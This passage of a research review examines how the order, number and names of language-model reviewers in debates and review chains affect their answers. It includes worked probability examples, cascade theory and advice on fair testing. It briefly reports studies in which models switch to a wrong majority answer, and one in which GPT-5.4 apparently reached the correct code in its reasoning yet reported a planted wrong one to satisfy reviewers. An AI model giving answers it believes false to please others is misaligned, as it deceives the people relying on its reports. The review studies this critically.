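Unlike anchoring, this account predicts that a model will be more influenced by an earlier answer when more models agree on it, and less influenced when one dissents. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) found both effects in an experiment with 23 models. Each additional peer that asserted a wrong answer made the models more likely to switch to it. One correct peer in an otherwise wrong majority lowered the switching rate by 7.5 points to 15.3 percent on MMLU, and by 16 points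 to 54.9 percent on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

The study also attributes the dissenter's effect to the content of its message rather than to the loss of unanimity itself. Peers that gave a reason were more persuasive than peers that only professed confidence. This fits informational conformity better than a simple tendency to agree.

*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) found an even stronger effect of majority size in an older model. It placed one model among six other agents and varied how many of them shared an opinion. When the majority shrank from six to three, Llama 3 70B's conformity rate fell from 69.9 to 32.6 percent. But under a different protocol, Qwen2-72B's conformity rate rose from 30.0 to 39.9 percent when the majority shrank from six to five.

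These results help explain why the strong model in Xu and colleagues' debates lost influence when it spoke last, after two copies of the same weak model. But a majority isn't always necessary to sway a later model. In Sachdeva and van Nuenen's debates, GPT-4.1 often followed a single earlier speaker.

Xu and colleagues also kept the strong model in last place and varied its prompt to make it more or less agreeable. Agreeableness is a personality trait that includes a willingness to accommodate other people. The high-agreeableness prompt cut the strong model's influence by 11.07 points, and the low-agreeableness prompt raised it by 9.55. The 20.6-point difference between the prompts is about as large as the 21-point effect of moving the model from last place to first, so a model's willingness to give way can matter as much as its position in the sequence. The experiment doesn't separate conformity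 from anchoring, because a less agreeable model might resist both.

### Does the model know the right answer?

A model that conforms may have changed its conclusion, or it may have reached the right conclusion but reported a different one. Shehata and Li tried to distinguish these cases by comparing GPT-5.4's written reasoning with its final code. With two reviewers on SWE-bench text, its reasoning score averaged 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1, but its accuracy was 0.23. They call the 0.45 difference the "Sovereignty Gap". They conclude that models often work out the correct code and then report a false one to satisfy the reviewers.

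The gap doesn't prove this, because a response could earn partial reasoning credit for citing some of the three facts without combining them into the correct code. So the 0.45 is not the share of puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved and then misreported.

Written reasoning is part of a model's output, so the reviewers in the prompt can influence it too. A stronger test would examine internal activations, the numbers a model computes between reading its input and producing each token. Researchers could check whether these numbers still encode the correct code when the model writes the wrong one, and whether that changes as the majority grows. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* reported in April 2026 that no studies had examined the internal mechanisms of conformity.

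### Where a text sits in the prompt

A language model processes a list of reviews as one long sequence of tokens and may not use every part equally. Liu and colleagues showed in 2023 that models often make less use of information in the middle of a long prompt than of information near the beginning or end. If text position causes an order effect, rearranging finished reviews should change the result without any change to their wording, and any review placed in a favored position should benefit.

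Zhang and colleagues tested this by rearranging the answers of ten agents before a single round of debate. The next table shows accuracy, in percent, on two sets of reasoning problems for the default order and for an order that puts the correct answers last.

| Model | Logic, default order | Logic, correct answers last | Geometry, default order | Geometry, correct answers last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
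| Qwen2.5-3B | 41.2 | 64.0 | 25.2 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.4 | 81.8 | 64.8 | 76.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 76.0 | 89.6 | 65.2 | 89.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.2 | 90.4 | 72.2 | 76.0 |
| Qwen-plus | 94.0 | 94.0 | 65.2 | 69.6 |

The gains were smaller on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, where they ranged from zero to 6.6 points.

Putting the correct answers last also groups them, and a block of matching answers might be more persuasive than the same answers scattered through the list. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried grouping the correct answers at the start. This gave lower accuracy than grouping them at the end, so grouping alone doesn't explain the gain. One sentence in their paper gives the opposite result, but it conflicts with their figures and conclusions.

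Another experiment used 40 correct and 40 incorrect answers to the same question, added to the prompt in different orders. Later answers had more influence whether they were right or wrong. After 40 answers on one side, 20 on the other were enough to change the outcome by 50 percent. Even when the prompt contained all 80 answers, accuracy varied with their order. This is direct evidence that an answer's position in the prompt matters, but the experiment covered only three questions and two small models.

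### First place can win too

Other experiments with fixed text found that text at the beginning of the prompt had an advantage. In *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, Fitch (2026) had Gemma 4-e4b, a small Google model, choose between two words, such as "Agile" and "Waterfall". The model was given two short texts, an older official guideline and a recent team update, that each recommended a different word. Fitch varied which text came first and which word each text recommended, so that any preference for a particular word cancelled out.

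The results are in nats, a logarithmic unit for changes in odds. An increase of one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.72, so even odds become 2.72 to 1, or a probability of 73 percent. In the condition that Fitch treats as the cleanest, the framing of the source had an effect of +1.054 nats, meaning that the model favoured the recent update, and position had an effect of −0.265 nats, meaning that it favoured whichever text came first. Both figures measure the distance from a neutral midpoint, so the difference between the two extremes is twice as large.

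Starting from even odds, these values mean the model would choose the recent update's word about 79 percent of the time when the update came first and 69 percent when it came second. Position changes the probability by 10 points, but the model is more likely to choose the update's word in both orders.

The position effect depended heavily on the prompt's wording, ranging from −0.172 to −0.884 nats across ten versions. If the odds were otherwise even, the model would choose the first text's word between 54 and 71 percent of the time. The effect was largest when the texts had neutral labels and differed only in the recommended word. Position may matter more when little else distinguishes the texts.

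The framing result should be treated cautiously as evidence about names. The prompt contrasted a recent source with an official one, and the model favored the recent one, so the result doesn't show that models defer to authority. In the cleanest condition, the text's wording changed along with its label, so Fitch can't separate their effects. The experiment also used only 13 pairs of project-management terms and one model.

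The effects were much larger when models had to summarise many texts. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2026) gave 15 models lists of 2,000 short items and asked which of two labels, such as positive or negative sentiment, was more common. Each list had 1,100 items with one label and 900 with the other, all of which two test models had classified correctly when shown them one at a time.

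Every model's accuracy differed by at least 40 percentage points between its best and worst orders, and for Gemma 4 26B A4B and Llama 4 Maverick the gap was about 90. Most models did best when the majority items came first, and over half did worst when those items were in the middle. The exact gaps are uncertain because most orders had at most 30 runs per model and each gap is between the best and worst of seven orders. But putting the majority items first still helped in lists of only 100 items.

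One likely reason is that the models didn't read the whole list carefully. Chen and colleagues examined 222 reasoning traces that ended in wrong answers. In 72 percent of them, the model mainly mentioned consecutive items from the beginning and typically stopped within the first 200. If the majority comes last, the first 900 items all have the minority label, so a model that stops within the first 200 will get the wrong answer. Prompts that stressed processing every item didn't consistently help. This kind of failure is less likely with three short reviews than with hundreds of comments on a large software project.

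### When position changes a real preference

The position a model favours can also depend on how good the options are. Yin and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B compare résumés and choose paint colours for a child's room. The models tended to choose the first option when both were good and the second when both were poor. With three options, some models tended to choose the middle one. For one of the four quality groups, GPT-4o-mini at a temperature of zero always chose the middle colour.

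An order effect does little harm if it only breaks ties. It does more harm when it makes a model choose an option it would otherwise score lower. Suppose a model scores option A at 5 and option B at 5.1, then adds 0.2 to whichever comes first. A wins by 5.2 to 5.1 when A is first, and B wins by 5.3 to 5 when B is first. Because the model always chooses the first option, it appears to score the two equally, but it scores B slightly higher before the order effect is added.

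Yin and colleagues looked for such hidden preferences by raising the temperature to 1, which makes the choices more random, and counting how often each option won across both orders. In the made-up example, B would win more often than A because the random variation sometimes overcomes the 0.2 bonus.

They tested four groups of colours with each of the three models. At a temperature of zero, the models chose the same position at least 98 percent of the time in all twelve combinations, regardless of colour. At a temperature of 1, they showed a statistically significant preference for one colour in eight of the twelve, so position had overridden a real preference in those cases at zero. The models are old, and choosing a colour is very different from checking a proof, but raising the temperature could also show whether a judge that always picks the first review has no preference between the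 reviews.

Together, these experiments don't support a general rule that the first or the last text has more influence. Zhang and colleagues' agents revised their own answers after reading full solutions, Fitch's model chose between two words, and Chen and colleagues' models had to count. The models also differed, so the experiments can't show which of these differences reversed the effect.

### How can both the first speaker and the last text have an advantage?

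Xu and colleagues found that the first speaker had an advantage, while Zhang and colleagues found that the answers listed last did. Both findings can be right, because changing the speaking order also changes what later models write.

The two effects can combine, as in this made-up version of the jacket debate. A final reader gives the last message a weight of 1.5 and every other message a weight of 1. If the models write independently and the prompt lists B's £80, C's £75 and A's £75 in that order, £80 has a total weight of 1 and £75 has 2.5, so the reader chooses £75.

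Now suppose the models answer in the same order but can read one another's messages. B opens with £80, and C adopts it. A still answers £75 and gets the larger weight for going last, but £80 now has a total weight of 2 against 1.5 for £75. £80 wins because B's answer changed C's before A wrote anything. If A goes first with £75, C adopts that, and B goes last with £80, the weights are reversed and £75 wins. In both cases the first model's answer wins, even though the reader gives the most weight to the last message.

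A debate with several rounds complicates this further, because the last message in one round comes immediately before the first speaker's next turn. If recent text has more influence, the last speaker gains some influence over that turn. This advantage disappears in the final round, when no other model reads the last message before the vote. Xu and colleagues may have had this effect in their four-round debates, but they measured only the combined result.

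Even when agents first answer independently, the last text doesn't always have an advantage. Ji's panel tended to lean towards the role that spoke first, but it had three agents with different roles, while Zhang and colleagues used ten copies of one model without roles.

### Swaps that would separate the causes

An experimenter can tell the four causes apart only by changing one feature of the prompt at a time. Researchers have tested something close to each of the necessary changes, but in studies that used different models, tasks and measures.

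| Change | Keep fixed | Cause it tests | Closest experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange the names on two reviews | Texts and places | Name deference | *LLMs Trust Their Own* changed the identity of a wrong majority |
| Move a finished review | Texts and names | Text position | Zhang and colleagues rearranged finished answers from copies of one model |
| Change how many reviews agree | The first review | Conformity | *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* varied the size of the majority |
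| Replace the first answer with an arbitrary one | Names, places and other reviews | Anchoring | Ning and colleagues replaced a draft with a placeholder |

To test for anchoring, researchers should tell the model that the first answer was chosen at random. Otherwise, a lean towards that answer could come either from anchoring or from the model giving extra weight to the first review because of its position in the text. A model that weighs reviews only as evidence should ignore an answer it knows is random, so movement towards that answer would suggest anchoring.

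Researchers can use Fitch's design to test names, content and position together. In the made-up example below, one review supports £75 and the other supports £80. The texts stay the same, but their order and the names on them change.

| Listed first | Listed second | Reader answers £75 |
|---|---|---|
| £75, signed Claude | £80, signed GPT | 80% |
| £80, signed GPT | £75, signed Claude | 70% |
| £75, signed GPT | £80, signed Claude | 60% |
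| £80, signed Claude | £75, signed GPT | 50% |

The £75 review wins an average of 70 percent of the time when it comes first and 60 percent when it comes second, so coming first raises its win rate by 10 points. It wins an average of 75 percent of the time with Claude's name on it and 55 percent with GPT's, so having Claude's name instead of GPT's raises its win rate by 20 points. Its average across all four prompts, which balance name and position, is 65 percent, which shows that the reader favours the review itself.

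Testing only the first two prompts would show the 10-point effect of position, but not whether a preference for £75 came from its argument or from Claude's name, which is always on it. In a pilot without full balancing, Fitch found that the model's preference for certain words was enough to create a false difference of 1.58 nats, much larger than the effect of position in the cleanest condition.

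To test for conformity as well, the experimenter could add a third review that supports either side, and try it in first, second and third place. When the second and third reviews support £80 and the first doesn't, the experiment would show whether the first keeps its influence despite being outnumbered. Fitch's study comes closest to this full design, but it used document labels instead of model names and had no majority.

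Speaking order can affect both where messages appear in the text and what the models write. To separate these effects, an experimenter could save the messages from a live debate in which the strong model spoke first, then show them to a fresh model in the original order and in reverse. Any difference would come from position, since the messages are the same. To measure the effect of what the models wrote, the experimenter could also show a fresh model the messages from a debate in which the strong model spoke last, rearranged so that each model's messages appear in the same places as before. Xu and colleagues compared only live debates, so it is unknown how much of their 21-point effect would remain with saved messages.

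## Should the strongest model speak first or last?

The strongest model should usually speak first if the weaker reviewers copy early answers or share the same mistakes. It should speak later if the weaker reviewers make different mistakes and are very reliable when they agree. The decision rule also matters, because a majority vote can overrule a strong model that speaks last, while a chain lets a weak last model overwrite the earlier answers.

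### Three recommendations for three different systems

Published advice on the best order seems contradictory, but each recommendation comes from a different kind of experiment. Xu and colleagues got better results with the strong model first, Shehata and Li recommend putting high-authority reviewers last, and Liang and colleagues warn against ending a chain with the weakest model.

| Study | What changed places | Source of wrong answers | Final answer |
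|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Models debating live | The models' own mistakes | Majority vote |
| Shehata and Li | Names in a prompt | A wrong code planted by the researchers | The answering model's |
| Liang and colleagues | Models in a chain | The models' own mistakes | The last model's |

Shehata and Li's advice doesn't address where to put the most accurate reviewer, because their groups of named reviewers always endorsed a wrong code. Any order that weakened the names' influence therefore helped. If a live reviewer is right 80 percent of the time, weakening its influence would usually do harm.

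The other two recommendations are compatible. Xu and colleagues' better order ended with two weak models, but each had only one of the three votes. In Liang and colleagues' chains, a weak model in last place determined the whole result.

### Information cascades

Economists studied a similar problem in people decades earlier. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) define an informational cascade as occurring when a person's best choice is to ignore their own information and follow those who went before. One of their examples is a referee who learns that two other journals have rejected the paper under review.

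Suppose many reviewers take turns judging whether a draft is right or wrong, and both are equally likely at the start. Each reviewer first checks the draft independently, and this check is correct 70 percent of the time. The reviewer then sees any earlier verdicts, but not the reasons for them, and states whichever verdict seems more likely.

If the first two reviewers return "wrong", the third should also return "wrong" even if its own check found no fault, because two checks outweigh one. The third verdict would be "wrong" either way, so it adds no information for the fourth reviewer. The fourth and every later reviewer are therefore in the same position as the third and also follow the first two.

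The first two reviewers are both right 49 percent of the time and both wrong 9 percent of the time. Otherwise they disagree, their verdicts cancel out, and the process restarts with the next pair, assuming that a reviewer keeps its own verdict when the evidence is balanced. A long line therefore settles on the correct verdict in 49 ÷ (49 + 9), or 84.5 percent of cases, and adding reviewers can't improve on that. A majority vote among independent reviewers would approach 100 percent accuracy as their number grew.

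In the version by Bikhchandani and colleagues, people toss a coin when the evidence is balanced, which hides some disagreements. For the same 70 percent accuracy, their formula gives a correct cascade only about 75 percent of the time.

They also considered people of unequal accuracy. If the most accurate person chooses first, everyone else follows and the group loses what the others know. A more accurate person who comes later can break a mistaken cascade. They therefore suggest that a group may do better if the least accurate people choose first.

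Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the theory with people. Participants took turns seeing a private draw from a hidden urn and publicly predicting which of two urns it came from. They earned money for correct answers. Cascades formed in most cases where the early predictions made it rational for later participants to ignore their own draws.

These participants announced only a prediction, whereas language models usually pass on their reasoning as well. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that when later people can see earlier people's private information as well as their choices, contrary evidence accumulates and can eventually reverse the group's decision. In the jacket example, a reviewer that writes "I calculated £75, but I accept the others' £80" gives the next model useful evidence that would be missing if the reviewer only argued for £80.

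Suzanne Weisband's 1992 study of face-to-face and computer-mediated human groups examined "first advocacy", the influence of the person who first argues for a decision. Xu and colleagues cite it for the claim that decisions often depend more on who speaks first than on who has the best information. This doesn't settle who should go first, because starting with the best-informed member gives that person's information more weight but may stop others from contributing theirs.

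### One strong reviewer and two weak ones

A simple example can show when each order is better. Suppose a question has two possible answers, equally likely at the start. On their own, one strong reviewer is right 80 percent of the time and two weak reviewers are each right 60 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. Each reviewer speaks once, knows how accurate the others are, and gives the answer that is more likely given its own view and what it has heard. If both answers are equally likely, it sticks with its own view.

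Odds make the comparison easier. The strong reviewer's view gives its answer odds of 80 to 20, or 4 to 1. A weak reviewer's view gives its answer odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1. The odds of independent views multiply, so two weak reviewers that agree give their answer odds of 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25 to 1.

If the strong reviewer speaks first, neither weak reviewer has enough evidence to contradict it, since 1.5 is less than 4. All three give the strong reviewer's answer, and the group is right 80 percent of the time under either decision rule.

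If the strong reviewer goes last, both weak reviewers give their own answers. The first has no earlier answer to consider. The second either agrees with the first or, if they disagree, faces even odds and keeps its own answer. The strong reviewer also keeps its own answer, because even when both weak reviewers agree, the odds that they are right are only 2.25 to 1. If the last answer is final, accuracy is again 80 percent.

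A majority vote does worse, because the two weak reviewers can outvote the strong one. They are both right 36 percent of the time. They split 48 percent of the time, and the strong reviewer's deciding vote is right in 80 percent of those cases. Accuracy is 36 + 0.8 × 48, or 74.4 percent.

Suppose the weak reviewers are right 70 percent of the time. Each one's odds of being right are 7 to 3, or 2.33 to 1, which are still too low to justify contradicting a strong reviewer that has spoken first. But when two agree, their combined odds are 5.44 to 1, so a strong reviewer that speaks last should adopt their answer. The weak reviewers are both right 49 percent of the time. They split 42 percent of the time, and the strong reviewer is then right in 80 percent of cases. Final accuracy is therefore 49 + 0.8 × 42, or 82.6 percent, under either rule.

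| Weak reviewers' accuracy | Strong first, either rule | Strong last, majority vote | Strong last, last answer final |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 74.4% | 80% |
| 70% | 80% | 82.6% | 82.6% |

### Why the answer changes at two-thirds

The best order changes when two weak reviewers that agree have exactly as much evidence as the strong one. If *p* is a weak reviewer's accuracy, this happens when

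2 × log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = log(0.8 ÷ 0.2) = log 4.

The logarithm of the odds measures the strength of a view, and the strengths of independent views add up. Suppose the strong reviewer is right 80 percent of the time, which is odds of 4 to 1, and two weak reviewers who disagree with it are each right with probability *p*. The two sides balance when 2 log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = log 4. Dividing both sides by 2 gives *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) = 2, so *p* is two-thirds. If the strong reviewer were right 90 percent of the time, its odds would be 9 to 1, and the weak reviewers would each need odds of 3 to 1, or 75 percent accuracy.

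The whole difference between the orders comes from questions where both weak reviewers disagree with the strong one. The next table shows how many of these there are per 1,000 questions.

| Weak reviewers' accuracy | Only the weak pair is right | Only the strong reviewer is right | Net effect of following the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72 | 128 | −56 |
| 70% | 98 | 72 | +26 |

These net effects are the 5.6 points that a majority vote loses and the 2.6 points that putting the strong model last gains in the previous table. To choose between the two orders, a developer needs to know which side is right more often when the weak reviewers agree with each other but not with the strong one.

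In this model, putting the strong reviewer in the middle works at least as well as putting it first or last. The first weak reviewer and then the strong reviewer each give their own answer. If they disagree, the last reviewer repeats the strong reviewer's answer when the weak reviewers' accuracy is below two-thirds, and gives its own when it is above. Under either rule, final accuracy is 80 percent when the weak reviewers are 60 percent accurate and 82.6 percent when they are 70 percent accurate. Xu and colleagues didn't test this position.

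### Larger groups

Some human institutions let junior members speak first to protect them from their seniors' influence. *Information aggregation in debate* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2001) cites a rule in the Talmud that in capital cases the lesser judges, who sat on the side benches, gave their opinions first. US Supreme Court justices used to discuss cases from most senior to most junior, then vote in the opposite order.

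Ottaviani and Sørensen modelled a decision maker who hears experts in turn and weighs each statement by the speaker's known accuracy. The experts want to appear well informed, but in the basic model they behave just like experts who only want to be right. If one expert's evidence outweighs all the others' combined, every order leads to the best possible decision. The strong reviewer meets this condition when the weak ones are right 60 percent of the time, so weighting the votes by accuracy would eliminate the drop to 74.4 percent. If no expert's evidence outweighs the rest combined, putting the most accurate expert first always loses useful information.

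But putting the strongest expert last isn't always best either. In one of their examples, four experts have accuracies of 62.5, 64.3, 73.5 and 83.3 percent. If they speak in that order and the first two agree, the odds that their answer is right are 3 to 1. The third expert's own odds are only 2.8 to 1, so it repeats their answer even if its private view differs. The strongest expert, with odds of 5 to 1, then overrules them if it disagrees. If the first three had all privately agreed, their combined views would have outweighed the fourth's, but the group never learns the third expert's view.

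If the last two experts swap places, the third expert is consulted whenever its view could change the decision. Based on the published accuracies, the original order is right 83.3 percent of the time, no better than the strongest expert alone, and the new order is right 85.3 percent of the time.

No speaking order uses all the information from five experts of nearly equal accuracy, because once the first two agree, none of the others has enough evidence to contradict them.

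### When most drafts are already right

The calculations so far assume that both answers are equally likely at the start, which isn't true when most drafts are right. Suppose that 75 percent of drafts are right, and that two reviewers with accuracies of 80 and 60 percent judge each draft in turn, with the second verdict final.

If the weak reviewer goes first, it should approve every draft, because the starting odds that the draft is right are 3 to 1 and its own judgment has odds of only 1.5 to 1. The strong reviewer then follows its own judgment and is right 80 percent of the time. If the strong reviewer goes first and objects, the odds become 4 to 3 against the draft, close enough for the weak reviewer's judgment to decide the outcome. Accuracy rises to 81 percent, so putting the strong reviewer first is slightly better, even though the weak reviewer makes the final decision.

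Ottaviani and Sørensen find this advantage for a range of starting odds. *Information aggregation and the order of speech*, a thesis about two experts concerned with their careers, also concludes that the senior expert should generally go first, but that letting the experts choose when to speak works even better.

### What if the reviewers weigh the evidence badly?

Real models may not know one another's accuracy, and they may copy too much or too little. The next table shows accuracy in percent for four kinds of behaviour. The strong reviewer is again 80 percent accurate and the weak ones 60 percent, with one round and even starting odds.

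| How reviewers treat earlier answers | Vote, strong first | Vote, strong last | Last answer final, strong first | Last answer final, strong last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weigh them by accuracy | 80 | 74.4 | 80 | 80 |
| Treat all reviewers as equally accurate | 74.4 | 74.4 | 74.4 | 74.4 |
| Ignore them | 74.4 | 74.4 | 60 | 80 |
| Always copy the first answer | 80 | 60 | 80 | 60 |

The strongest of the three reviewers should therefore go first if the others copy the first answer, and last if reviewers ignore earlier answers and the last answer is final. Real models fall somewhere between these extremes. Liang and colleagues' weakest model was closer to ignoring earlier answers, since chains that ended with it lost many correct answers from stronger models.

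Excessive deference varies by model and task. In Shehata and Li's experiment, two reviewers' supposed agreement led GPT-5.4 to adopt the wrong code in 74 percent of runs on SWE-bench text, compared with about 17 percent for Gemini and none for Claude. On Multi-Challenge text, naming a single reviewer that endorsed nothing cut GPT-5.4's accuracy from 0.98 to 0.25, but made almost no difference on the other two sets of text. Developers can't assume a model that resists other reviewers on one task will do so on another.

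### Shared mistakes

Two reviewers that make the same mistakes provide less evidence than two independent ones. Suppose the weak reviewers are each right 70 percent of the time but always give the same answer. If the strong reviewer speaks last and the majority wins, the pair decides every result, so accuracy is 70 percent instead of the 82.6 percent expected from independent reviewers. If the last answer is final, the strong reviewer also adopts the pair's answer when it counts them as two independent opinions. If the strong reviewer speaks first and the weak ones defer to it, accuracy is still 80 percent.

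The recommendation can reverse even when the reviewers' mistakes only partly overlap. Two reviewers at 70 percent accuracy agree on 58 percent of two-answer questions if their mistakes are independent. If they instead agree on more than two-thirds, their shared answer is right less than 80 percent of the time, and the strong reviewer should no longer follow it. This assumes that the strong reviewer's mistakes are independent of theirs.

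In Xu and colleagues' debates, the two weak agents probably often made the same mistakes. They were copies of one model running at temperature zero, so they would usually have given the same answer if asked separately. Their agreement was therefore weak evidence that an answer was correct, but they still cast two of the three votes.

### Several rounds

A second round should help when the strong reviewer speaks last, because the weak reviewers can then respond to its answer. In the example where the weak reviewers are 60 percent accurate, they would switch to the strong reviewer's answer, raising the accuracy of a majority vote from 74.4 to 80 percent. With weak reviewers at 70 percent, the vote's accuracy would stay at 82.6 percent. If the strong reviewer spoke first, accuracy would stay at 80 percent in both cases, because the weak reviewers would never give their own answers.

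If reviewers weighed evidence correctly, putting the strongest model last would therefore work at least as well as putting it first in a debate of several rounds. Xu and colleagues found that putting it first worked better over four rounds, so an information cascade among well-informed reviewers can't fully explain the result. Their debate prompt included no information about the other agents' accuracy. The strong model may have deferred too readily to the weak ones, or the weak ones may have kept their first answers after it spoke.

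The simple model also doesn't explain why both orders in Xu and colleagues' study were more accurate on average than the strong model alone. Under the simple model's assumptions, putting the strong reviewer first can only match that reviewer's own accuracy. Real debaters exchange arguments, can reconsider their answers and choose among more than two options, all of which might help.

A further test by Xu and colleagues suggests that the weak models contributed something useful. With the strong model last, they prompted it to be less agreeable, then also prompted the weak models to be more agreeable. The second change raised the strong model's influence from 68.4 to 71.4 percent, but accuracy fell from 68.1 to 67.2 percent. The drop is small enough that it could be chance, but the strong model's added influence didn't improve accuracy.

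### What to measure before choosing an order

The most useful measurement is how often each side is right when the weaker reviewers agree with each other but disagree with the strongest one. A developer can have every model answer the same questions separately and count these cases. Suppose this happens on 100 of 500 questions, with the weaker pair right on 30, the strongest model right on 55 and both sides wrong on 15. Following the pair would give 25 fewer correct answers than following the strongest model, so an order or vote that lets the pair overrule it is a bad choice. The count includes the effect of shared mistakes and works for questions with more than two answers, so the developer doesn't need the formula.

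The developer also needs to measure how often each model changes its answer after seeing right or wrong answers from the other reviewers. A strong model that often abandons correct answers shouldn't come after a weak majority. In a chain, a weak model that often replaces correct answers shouldn't go last.

For systems that review drafts, the better order also depends on the share of drafts that are already right. In the two-reviewer example, putting the stronger reviewer first was better when 75 percent of drafts were right, but if only half had been right, both orders would have been right 80 percent of the time. All of these measurements should come from the kind of task the system will handle, since accuracy and deference can change with the task.

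## How can order sensitivity be tested fairly?

A fair test sends the same questions through every order of reviewers and changes nothing else. It then compares the differences between orders with how much the answers vary when the same order is run twice. Several of the studies described so far ran each order only once, so they could not make this comparison.

### Keep everything else fixed

Many parts of a system besides the order can change its answers. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) defines a judge by six parts: the exact model version, the template that formats its prompt, the marking instructions, the decoding settings, the parser that extracts the verdict, and the software that serves the model. Under this definition, changing any part creates a new judge. A system with several reviewers has these six parts for each model, plus a number of rounds, a rule about what each model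 can read, and a decision rule.

Parsing failures are easy to overlook. If the parser often fails to read one model's format, and that model writes the final answer in only one of the orders, the lost answers will look like an order effect. Counting the failures separately for each order would reveal this.

Results also go out of date when the models change. According to *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), position bias has almost disappeared from the 2026 language models it tested as judges. But in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), MiniMax-M2.7 still changed 14.7 percent of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places. Both studies concern the order of answers, but the same caution applies to the order of reviewers, so a developer who replaces a model needs to repeat the test.

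A fair test must give every order the same questions. In *Task presentation and execution paths shape LLM mathematical performance* (2026), a model answered mathematics problems with the help of a draft and four candidate answers. It was right on 35 of 48 problems when the reference answer came first among the candidates and on 26 of 53 when it came third. The two groups contain different problems, so the 24-point gap may exist because the first group was easier. When the researchers reordered the candidates on 97 problems, some individual results changed, but the average differences were small.

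The timing of the runs matters too. If an experimenter runs every debate with the strong model first on Monday and every debate with it last on Friday, an unannounced model update on Wednesday could cause the whole difference. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* acknowledges that the fixed schedule of its first study left room for this kind of drift. It reports a repeat of the study with a schedule that balanced when each condition ran and which condition came just before it. A simpler precaution is to run all the orders for one question close together, in a random sequence.

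The experimenter also has to decide whether to test naming, listing or speaking order. Only a test of speaking order requires the models to write everything again for each order.

### Which orders to run

With three reviewers, it usually makes sense to run all six orders. With four or more, a smaller set may be necessary.

A Latin square is a set of orders in which every reviewer takes every place exactly once. The simplest way to make one is by rotation, which for reviewers A, B, C and D gives ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. Comparing the four results shows, for example, whether the system does better when A comes first than when A comes last.

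Rotation has a weakness. B comes immediately after A in three of the four orders and never comes immediately after C or D. If B tends to copy A, the results can't separate the effect of B's place from the effect of reading A just before. Another set of four orders avoids this:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | A | B | D | C |
| Order 2 | B | C | A | D |
| Order 3 | C | D | B | A |
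| Order 4 | D | A | C | B |

Each reviewer still takes each place once, and now also comes immediately after each of the other three once. Statisticians call this balance for first-order carry-over, the effect of one item in a sequence on the next. This balance requires ten orders for five reviewers and all six possible orders for three.

Testing only four of the 24 possible orders can't reveal every effect. A model in a debate reads everything written before its turn, so the effect of one reviewer's place can depend on where the others are. In Sachdeva and van Nuenen's debates, GPT-4.1 had an advantage from speaking first when Claude spoke third, but not when Claude spoke second. A balanced set of four orders estimates the average effect of each place well, but it may include only one of the two orders needed to detect such a difference, or neither.

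Random orders are a reasonable alternative when there are many reviewers. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), judges scored each item ten times while the researchers varied the order of the possible scores in the prompt. The paper compared ten balanced orders with ten random ones, and agreement with human ratings didn't clearly differ in 10 of 12 comparisons.

Testing more orders can raise the flip rate, because each extra order gives an answer another chance to change. Khan and L (2026) measured this in *Maya a1* with Laya, a small model that picks one option from a list. Among the five-option questions whose answers changed under at least one of five orders, two random orders revealed the change in 56 percent and four orders in 92 percent. On 270 texts, each with 12 possible topics, Laya's flip rate was 26.7 percent with six orders and 35.2 percent with 24. A flip rate is therefore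 hard to interpret without the number of orders tested, and two systems' rates are comparable only if that number is the same for both.

No order is automatically neutral. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) tested each question in its original order, in reverse and in six random orders. It used the original order only as a reference point, without assuming it was the least biased. A pipeline's current order can likewise serve as a reference point, but it isn't necessarily the least biased.

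### Vary names and places separately

Labels such as "Reviewer 1" or "Answer A" usually stay with a place in the prompt, so moving a text also changes its label. In *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*, Agrawal and Mamidi (2026) separated the effect of the label from that of the position. They tested three typed decision models, which return a choice with probabilities instead of writing text. Each model compared 1,500 pairs of short texts in each of three tasks and saw every pair in four versions: the original, one with the labels swapped, one with the texts swapped, and one with both swapped.

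Let A1 be the probability that the model chooses a text when it comes first with the label A, B2 the probability when it comes second with the label B, and so on. The two effects are then

effect of first place = (A1 + B1 − A2 − B2) ÷ 2

effect of label B = (B1 + B2 − A1 − A2) ÷ 2.

When Cloudflare's Clef Flash chose the funnier of two texts, placing a text first had an effect of 0.0 percentage points, and labeling it B had an effect of −8.6 points. An ordinary swap test always labels the first text A, so it compares only A1 (labeled A, placed first) with B2 (labeled B, placed second). The difference between them equals the place effect minus the label effect, so the test would have shown an 8.6-point advantage for first place, when the model actually favored the label A. On summaries, the same model favored the label B by 8.2 points, and an ordinary swap test would have shown an advantage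 for second place.

The earlier four-prompt test of reviewers' names and positions has the same design. If the system also numbers its reviewers, the numbers need to be swapped separately.

### Run the same order again

Setting a model's temperature to zero doesn't guarantee the same answer twice. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) reports that when an identical judge was rerun at temperature zero, its main verdict matched the original in 96.7 percent of cases in one rerun and 93.3 percent in another. *Jagged Judges* (2026) found similar variation in leading models, with 2 to 9 percent of verdicts changing when a judgment was repeated at temperature zero or with a random string added to the prompt.

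Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini choose between two good answers to each of 29 questions. In ten trials per question at temperature zero, 2.8 percent of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and 7.9 percent of GPT-4.1-mini's differed from the model's most common verdict on that question. On one question, half of GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts did. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the two answers between trials, so these figures combine ordinary variation with any effect of order. A noise floor should come from runs that keep the order the same.

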